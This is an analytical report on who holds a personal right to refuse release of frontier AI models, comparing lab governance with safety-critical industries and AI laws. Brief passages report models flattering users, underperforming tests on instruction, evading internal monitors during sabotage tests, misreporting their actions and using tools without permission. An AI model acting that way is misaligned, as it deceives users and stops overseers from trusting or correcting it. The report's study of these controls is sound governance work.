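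Outside reviewers comment after the chief executive and the RSO have made their decision. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic must commission a public external review only if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The trust can ask for a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic gave the trust both powers in April, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026).

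### The end of the unilateral commitment to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had a firmer basis for refusing, because the company had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it will not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

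Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay, both for models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors can make that argument for their own models, it will delay if necessary to match them. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. In a later revision, it clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

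The company may be right about the effect of pausing when others don't, but the change makes the RSO's job harder. A Qualified Person can refuse a batch by pointing to a limit it failed to meet, and an RSO could once have pointed to a missing safeguard in a similar way. Now the RSO may have to persuade the chief executive that a delay is worth it even if a competitor uses the time to get ahead.

The old commitment was also weaker than it looked because Anthropic could remove it. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. The policy had nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

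Some of the changes came shortly before the decisions they affected. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said the dangers at that level came mainly from large numbers of users, so a few dishonest employees made little difference. That may well be true, but a medicines company would have to convince a regulator before widening its permitted dose range a week before testing a batch.

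In 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses in following its own policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. The policy now requires an outside firm to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures, though the firm does not assess whether the decisions were right.

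### OpenAI's advisers and decision-makers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of senior people from different parts of the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff test whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research, and compile a Capabilities Report.
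2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has reached a "High" threshold, where it significantly increases existing dangers, or a "Critical" one, where it could create a new kind of threat.
3. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards insufficient and suggests changes.
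5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

An appendix to the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a designee, and makes that person responsible for accepting the remaining risk. Formally, then, Sam Altman accepts the risk at OpenAI unless he has delegated the decision. But Altman is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, and no independent officer has to agree with him. Griffin was in much the same position at NASA when he approved *Discovery*'s launch.

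OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision. In 2024 the company announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer science professor Zico Kolter, would have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. This is the strongest right to refuse in OpenAI's rules, and Altman does not sit on the committee. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever used this authority, he declined to say because its proceedings were confidential, so people outside OpenAI cannot tell whether it has ever objected to a release.

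| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Internal experts | Testing and safeguards staff |
| Advises | Other staff and, usually, outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Board's part | Told afterwards, but must approve with the trust if the case leans on competitors' risks | Oversees decisions and can delay or reverse them |

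OpenAI's rules also let it lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These limits are more definite than Anthropic's, but they do not require a board vote.

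In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In the new document, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. A military duty holder does something similar when setting an operating envelope.

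The section on responsibility in OpenAI's new document names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, and no individuals. It refers readers to the older framework's appendix for details of who approves a deployment. Several officers, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, may propose changes to the new document, and the legal department oversees the process. The board's safety committee sees material changes, and OpenAI publishes them within 30 days.

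### Releases that avoided or overrode a check

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022 Microsoft tested the then unreleased GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it. According to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a biography of Altman, one of OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

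The joint board could not refuse a test it did not know about. Drug companies must keep uncertified batches out of saleable stock. The equivalent for a model would be a technical lock that stopped engineers from making it available until the approval was on file.

Hagey also reported that in 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman this. If the account is right, the model nearly went without review because of one conversation, and this was caught only because Murati asked. The 2025 framework partly fixes the problem by giving the Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

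In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the model's scores looked good and users in a trial liked it. The new version turned out to be excessively flattering. It agreed with users' doubts, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release and later said that going ahead had been the wrong decision.

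The testers, like the safety adviser on the ferry, could object but could not stop the release, and they had no measurement to counter the good scores. Boisjoly had the same difficulty with the O-rings, where the stakes were far higher. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

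On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. No OpenAI model had reached that level before. In this situation, the 2025 framework called for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

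OpenAI halted some of its work. It had already paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further restrictions, including a hold on its largest planned training run, while smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. Its August and September updates do not give a date when it settled what a Critical standard required, so it is hard to judge whether it followed its own instruction.

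OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The people deciding on Astra were therefore working from rules that the company considered out of date.

One of OpenAI's good new rules applies when the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary during training or testing. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff therefore need a reason to continue, unlike the manager on Claymore, who wanted a reason to stop. The rule covers work inside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during such work, so approval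 at public release would have come too late to prevent it.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, the model took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a web browser and turn them into a working attack, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI still chose the stricter rating.

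It released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the main grounds:

- Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.
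- A monitoring system would check the model's reasoning and actions and could stop a task.
- Only a small group of testers would have access for advanced cybersecurity work at first, followed by approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Safety depends heavily on restricting access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed 2.4% of requests to write trial attack code with its ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Because the two versions have different operating limits, it would be sensible to record a separate approval for each.

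Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol, even though it needed monitoring most. OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to do badly on a test without being noticed, it succeeded, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI reported these findings openly and noted that Astra had acted under instruction.

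Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's warnings about its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It added that seeing no failures in the tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. An experienced tester would already have known this, but if the people who approved the release read only the first version, they had a more reassuring summary than the public has now.

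In its only sentence on the decision, OpenAI says an internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. The sentence does not name an individual or mention the board's safety committee. Under the framework's appendix, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, but an outsider has to infer this from the rules. Griffin, by contrast, had publicly accepted the risk of launching *Discovery*.

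The US government did not approve the release either. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, referred to a government review of the model. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this review was voluntary and explicitly not a form of clearance.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but researchers had raised concerns about it during internal testing, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it tended to go ahead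 without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

This is the clearest public case of a frontier lab refusing to release a finished model on safety grounds. OpenAI was also doing what it had promised after the GPT-4o episode, when it said that deception could block a launch. The testers' concerns prevailed this time, perhaps because they could show that the model did worse than the previous one on particular tests. That comparison gave them something like the medicine maker's specification.

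It is less clear whether anyone exercised a right to refuse. Jain gave the reasons, but the Safety Advisory Group, Altman or the board's committee could have made the decision, and Altman may have agreed as soon as he saw the results. If everyone agreed, the episode shows that OpenAI can act on bad test results, but not what would have happened if Jain had wanted to stop the model and Altman had wanted to release it.

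OpenAI also lost fairly little by cancelling, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the company expected its next models to be even more capable. By mid-November customers were using GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rated Critical for cybersecurity. Refusing would be much harder if OpenAI had just fallen behind a competitor and had nothing else to release.

In an earlier case, Altman announced in July 2025 that OpenAI would postpone a model that anyone could download, because it needed time for more safety tests. He said the company could not take the model back once it was public. OpenAI released it about three weeks later. Altman visibly made this decision, but he was delaying his own company's product and did not have to overcome anybody's objection.

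### Google DeepMind's councils

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* use "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and the company releases the model only after an appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale uses of its models inside Google.

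A safety case is a better basis for a decision than test scores, because someone has to argue that the protections are sufficient for a particular use. But the Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, and it did not prevent the fatal crash. Google DeepMind's will work better only if its readers are prepared to reject it.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework mentions three bodies that might review the company's plans: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The people involved are senior and publicly known, but the framework does not make any one of them accountable for a release.

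On a council, an expert on biological weapons and an expert on computer security can each catch what the other would miss. Google DeepMind could keep that advantage and still require one member to accept the risk by name. Microsoft's 2025 framework comes a little closer to this by giving the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance, or to their delegates. Also in 2025, xAI said it intended to designate "risk owners" but did not identify them.

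### Outside assessors inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

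These rights allow an assessor to see and to publish, but not to hold back a model. An assessor who found a serious fault a week before a launch could warn the decision-makers and, if they went ahead anyway, tell the public later. The assessor is in a stronger position than the GPT-4o testers were, because a lab cannot demote someone it does not employ. But the lab can end the agreement, so an assessor who expects to publish several critical reports has to consider whether the lab will still allow access for the next one.

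Outside assessors such as METR could be most useful to the people who already have a say in releases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or a member of OpenAI's safety committee may be unable to check test results from the teams building the model, like a military duty holder who has to trust a contractor. A second account from METR would give a director who doubted the company's summary specific questions to ask before the launch.

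## AI laws and rules that require a named responsible person

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a named person to approve a frontier model before its release. In 2024, California's legislature passed a weaker bill that would have required a senior officer of each large lab to sign a yearly statement on safety. The governor vetoed it, and the state laws that followed put duties on companies.

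| Rule | Status | Who must be appointed | Can that person stop a release? | Penalty on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Senior compliance staff and a signing officer | No | None of its own in the final text |
| California SB 53 | In force | Nobody | – | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Probably nobody | – | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | An executive who monitors risk, among others | Only if the company allows it | None |
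| China's algorithm rules | In force | A person responsible for algorithm security | No | Possible fines under a separate law |
| British defence rule JSP 936 | In force | A Responsible AI Senior Officer | Unclear | None of its own |

### California's vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required each company to designate senior staff to make sure employees and contractors followed the company's safety plan, and it required an officer to sign a document about the company's compliance.

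The April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) already required companies to designate senior staff, and later versions changed this duty little. The final version added an outside auditor, who would have assessed the company's "designation and empowerment" of these people every year and could have reported that a lab had given the job to somebody with no staff or authority.

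The signed document changed more. In every version the signer was the chief technology officer or a more senior officer.

| Version | What the officer signed | Criminal penalty for lying |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | A yearly certificate of compliance | Perjury, but only for a separate certificate that a model had no hazardous capability |
| 5 June 2024 | A yearly certificate of compliance | Perjury |
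| Passed in late August 2024 | A yearly statement of compliance, with the first due within 30 days of release | None in the bill |

The perjury clause caused a fierce argument. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned of jail for misrepresenting what a model could do. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* argued more carefully that leading researchers disagreed about which protections were "appropriate", so a developer would have to swear to having met a standard that nobody could define.

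Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that perjury requires an intentional lie: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) supported this reading, adding that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, because intent is hard to prove. It also noted a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company.

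Wiener was right that a chief technology officer who sincerely misjudged a model would have had a good legal defence. But the objection about vague standards still has some merit, because a person can suffer a great deal from a charge that fails, as Kaluza and Vidrine did after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

The clause would also have done little about officers who sincerely believed an assurance they had not checked, as Carlos Abarca seems to have done before TSB's computer migration.

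Wiener removed the clause in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from a group that campaigned for the bill, explained that the certificate had become a statement to the state's attorney general, subject to existing law on false documents. Brookings thought this might make little practical difference and considered another amendment, which the lab Anthropic had requested, more damaging. Under that amendment, the attorney general could no longer sue over careless practices alone, but only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent.

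In the text that the California Legislature passed, the statement had to describe how the signing officer verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed and the tests that supported the conclusion. It also had to give contact details for any outsiders the officer relied on. These less famous requirements might have done more good than the threat of perjury. Under a similar rule, Abarca would have had to tell TSB's board that his confidence came from a supplier's letter written before the tests were finished.

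Refusing to sign still could not have blocked a model's release. The first statement was due up to 30 days after release, and if the chief technology officer refused to sign, the chief executive could sign instead, as Kilminster did at Thiokol. The bill did forbid releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that duty fell on the company, as did the main fines. Those fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

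Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered models because of their size and cost, even if nobody used them in risky settings, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not mention the officer's statement or the senior staff, so the veto is not evidence that he opposed either.

### California and New York since the veto

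Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it relied on transparency. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" and how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model. The company does not have to designate an officer or obtain anyone's signature.

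The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The company pays it, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single fine would always be less than 0.2% of a large company's annual revenue.

SB 53 could nevertheless give some legal backing to a right to refuse, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. If a lab's framework required a named safety officer to sign off on every model release, and the chief executive released a model without that signature, the attorney general could sue the company. But the lab writes the framework and can change it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop the signature requirement, release the model the next day and publish its explanation weeks later.

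The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers approved in 2025 went further, requiring developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

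Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of their own provisions. California's text has no duty to designate senior personnel, so New York's amended law probably no longer has one.

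New York could bring back officer certification without passing another bill, if its Department of Financial Services has the power to extend to AI labs a requirement it already places on banks and insurers. An office within the department will administer the law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains, and the department has broad power to make rules under it. The banks and insurers it supervises must already submit a yearly cybersecurity filing, signed by both the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer. The two must either certify that the company materially complied with the rules or acknowledge that it did not, so a security chief who thinks the controls are inadequate can sign an acknowledgment instead of a false certification.

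### Europe's separation of roles

The EU has the most detailed rules on who should do what inside a lab. Its Code of Practice is an optional way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, who led the drafting of its safety chapter, divide responsibility for severe risks among several people and bodies:

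- a board committee or other independent body oversees how the company manages the risks;
- executives who run activities such as research or product development manage the risks that those activities create;
- at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work;
- an internal auditor or someone similar checks that the system is working.

Under the code, the executive who monitors risk must not also run the activities that create it, a rule that would have excluded Robert Lund at Thiokol. The company must also give these people adequate resources. But the code does not require the monitoring executive's signature for release, so a company can comply while leaving the final decision to the chief executive.

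Outsiders may not learn who holds these roles, since a company can publish a framework without names, as OpenAI did.

The AI Act's penalties also fall on the company. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, began on 2 August 2026.

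Another part of the AI Act requires a company to draw up a signed declaration before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. The declaration must state that the system complies with the law and give the signer's name and job. However, the person signs on the company's behalf and accepts no personal responsibility for the risk. These rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They cover particular uses of AI, so a general-purpose model does not need a declaration merely because it is powerful.

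### China's algorithm security officers

Since March 2022, China has required companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. To register, a company must submit an assessment of the algorithm's risks and name a person responsible for algorithm security, whom the regulator can contact if something goes wrong.

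The named person has no special power over a launch. A company has ten working days after starting a service to register its algorithm, so the form may reach the regulator when millions of people are already using the product. The algorithm rules allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) on the company. China's Cybersecurity Law is harsher on individuals, because it lets the authorities fine the managers directly responsible for a violation. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum to 1 million yuan for the most serious cases. The person named on the form as responsible for security would be an obvious candidate for such a fine, despite having had no formal right to prevent the violation.

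In China, a company normally has to pass a security assessment and register before it offers a chatbot or other generative AI service to the public, and officials can hold up the launch until they are satisfied. The company's security officer may help prepare the application, but the regulator has the power to refuse it.

### Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) comes closer to requiring personal risk acceptance. Each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). When an AI system moves from one organisation to another, for instance from a procurement agency to the Army, the new RAISO must "understand and accept the risk of using the product".

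An organisation can itself approve projects with minor or moderate ethical risks, but those with critical risks need approval from the ministry's second permanent secretary (one of its most senior civil servants) or, in exceptional cases, ministers. If the risks are unacceptable, work on the system or use of it must stop until the risks are manageable. The directive does not make the RAISO responsible for ordering the halt.

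A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described a more modest role, "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". It reported that 17 organisations had nominated RAISOs. These officers submit yearly statements on how their organisation governs AI, oversee training and make sure staff know where to take a problem. They do not certify AI systems and are not responsible for deploying them.

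This is hard to reconcile with accepting the risk of a particular product. A RAISO who had to accept the risk of software that identifies targets would presumably want to keep it out of service until the tests were good enough, but neither document clearly gives them that power. If the software were part of an aircraft, the aviation duty holder could still stop routine flying. JSP 936 is also an internal rule, so it cannot create a criminal offence, and it has limited effect on the companies that supply the technology. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the ministry does not expect suppliers to appoint their own RAISOs.

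### Why protection for reporting is not a right to refuse

SB 53 gives new rights and protection to any "covered employee", meaning someone at an AI company who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

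Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who makes a report monthly updates on what the developer has done about it. Directors and officers receive the reports at least quarterly, except for any that accuse them.

SB 53's new protections are for employees, so an assessor who works inside Anthropic but is employed by METR would probably not qualify. SB 1047 would have protected a wider group, which expressly included corporate officers, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. In the EU, the general whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and board members. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would protect AI workers nationally.

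None of these measures lets anyone block a model's release. In a hypothetical case, a lab's rules require Okafor, its head of safety testing, to sign before each release. Okafor refuses because the tests for sabotage are unfinished, and tells the attorney general. If the lab demotes Okafor and Okafor can show that the report contributed to the demotion, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted Okafor anyway. A court can also order temporary protection while the case continues. These are strong protections for Okafor's job, but the lab could still change its rules or ask Okafor's deputy to sign, and release the model the same day.

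Okafor may not qualify for protection under SB 53. A signer can reasonably refuse because the evidence is insufficient, but SB 53 protects a report about danger only if the person making it has reasonable cause to believe that a specific danger exists. Boisjoly would have had trouble meeting that test on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, since he could not quantify the risk from the cold.

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is more useful to a reluctant signer because it also forbids employers from punishing an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal. New York has a similar rule. If the chief executive told Okafor to sign a safety statement that both knew to be false, Okafor could refuse and would have a good claim against the lab for any punishment. But releasing a poorly tested model is often legal, and then the law does not protect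 Okafor for withholding a signature.

### Release control by the US government

In 2026, the US government had the strongest power to stop a frontier model. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

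The withdrawal shows that a state can stop a model even if everyone who approved it inside the company objects, a power no safety officer at a lab has. The withdrawal also came after release, so it was more like a product recall than a refusal to sign off.

The government's power is a poor substitute for a named signer. Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and a model that poses no such risk can still deceive its users or sabotage safety research. Labs also have no settled standard to rely on, as drug makers have in a medicine's specification. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). If officials examine a model and allow it, the public cannot tell who made that judgement or what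 evidence they saw.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. That fine would give a lab a much stronger reason to delay deployment than SB 53 does, but the bill relies on government testing and would not give a lab's safety officer the power to block a deployment by refusing to sign off.

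## What the cases share, and how a sign-off loses its force

A military duty holder, a medicines company's Qualified Person (QP) and a bank's senior manager are each named as personally accountable for a risk. The duty holder can ground a fleet of helicopters, but the bank manager has no formal power to delay a computer migration. At frontier AI labs, the closest equivalent is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

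| Role | Who appoints | What a refusal stops | Who can override | What protects the holder | What the holder personally risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British aviation duty holder | Service chief, with the regulator's endorsement | Routine flying | On operations, a commander who accepts the risk | Separate reporting line; superiors may not influence safety decisions | Prosecution; next posting |
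| Offshore installation manager | Company that owns or runs the installation | Work on that installation | No clear rule, but managers on shore have influence | Company's duty to provide resources | Prosecution; own life |
| NASA technical authority | NASA | A launch, until a higher level decides | NASA's administrator | Funding and reporting line outside the programme | Mainly career |
| Qualified Person | Manufacturer, from legally qualified candidates | Sale of the batch | Nobody, though another QP might certify it | Regulator must hear of an unexpected replacement | Suspension; discipline; sometimes prosecution |
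| Senior manager in a British bank | Bank, with regulators' approval | Nothing | Nobody needs to | Regulator must prove a failure to take reasonable steps | Fine; career; prison if a reckless decision ruins the bank |
| Anthropic's RSO | Policy does not say | Probably a release | Policy does not say | Nothing specific to the post | Mainly job and shares |

OpenAI has no such officer. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a board committee can delay a release.

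### Which differences mattered most

The size of the personal penalty explains little about whether people refuse to sign off. The well site leaders on the Deepwater Horizon could have died if they misread the pressure test, and they still accepted a bad result. A QP has much less to fear and finds it much easier to refuse. Three other things seem to matter more: a standard agreed in advance, evidence that the project team does not control, and tolerable consequences for stopping.

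A QP can reject tablets with 92% of the stated dose because the company and its regulator agreed on a 95% minimum long before, but Boisjoly had no agreed temperature limit for the shuttle's O-rings. OpenAI's decisions show the same contrast. It released GPT-4o despite its testers' vague unease but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when researchers could show that it did worse than its predecessor.

A standard doesn't help a signer who never learns that the product falls short of it. The minister who announced that Ajax was ready asked five senior people for reassurance, but they all had a stake in the programme. TSB's Carlos Abarca relied on a letter from the supplier whose work he was vouching for. A stronger right to refuse would not have changed either decision, because both believed what they had been told.

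Most of the refusals that held were also fairly easy for the organisation to accept. The RAF could do without cadet gliders, NASA had another capsule to bring the Starliner astronauts home, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. Before the *Challenger* launch and on the Claymore platform, stopping had an immediate downside and the organisation had no such fallback. So there is little evidence that a named signer can stop something the organisation badly wants. The record may understate how often refusals work, though, because a refusal that prevents a disaster leaves no disaster for an inquiry to investigate.

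### Going round the signer

The simplest way to get around a refusal is to have somebody else sign, as Thiokol did when Kilminster signed after McDonald had declined. Outsiders may notice that the signer's name changed late, or that the person with sign-off authority left soon after a dispute. European law requires a medicines company to report the unexpected replacement of its Qualified Person (QP), but not to report that it quietly asked a second QP to sign.

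People can also escalate an objection until they find someone willing to accept the risk. Before the shuttle flight STS-121, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching, but the administrator went ahead. Escalation is useful when the senior person brings money or new evidence. It is a bad sign when responsibility for a risk has passed through three people and none of them has fixed the problem. NASA's procedure for formal dissent helps an objection reach the top without being watered down, but the person there is usually responsible for the schedule as well as for safety.

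Some decisions never reach the signer because somebody has classified them as not needing sign-off. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Labels such as "pilot", "preview" and "internal use" deserve scrutiny if the activity exposes people to the same danger as a full release. OpenAI now lets its Safety Advisory Group settle doubtful cases, but the group can do so only if it hears about them.

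Timing can also keep a decision away from the signer. Under MOD's *Regulatory Article 1020*, a programme's senior responsible owner owns a new aircraft's safety case from the concept stage until the aircraft passes to its users. The future duty holder can object, and the programme board must record the objection in its minutes. But while the design is still easy to change, the person answerable for delivering the aircraft also owns the argument that it is safe. Anthropic has a similar gap for models it uses only internally. If it determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and its staff may be using the model during that time.

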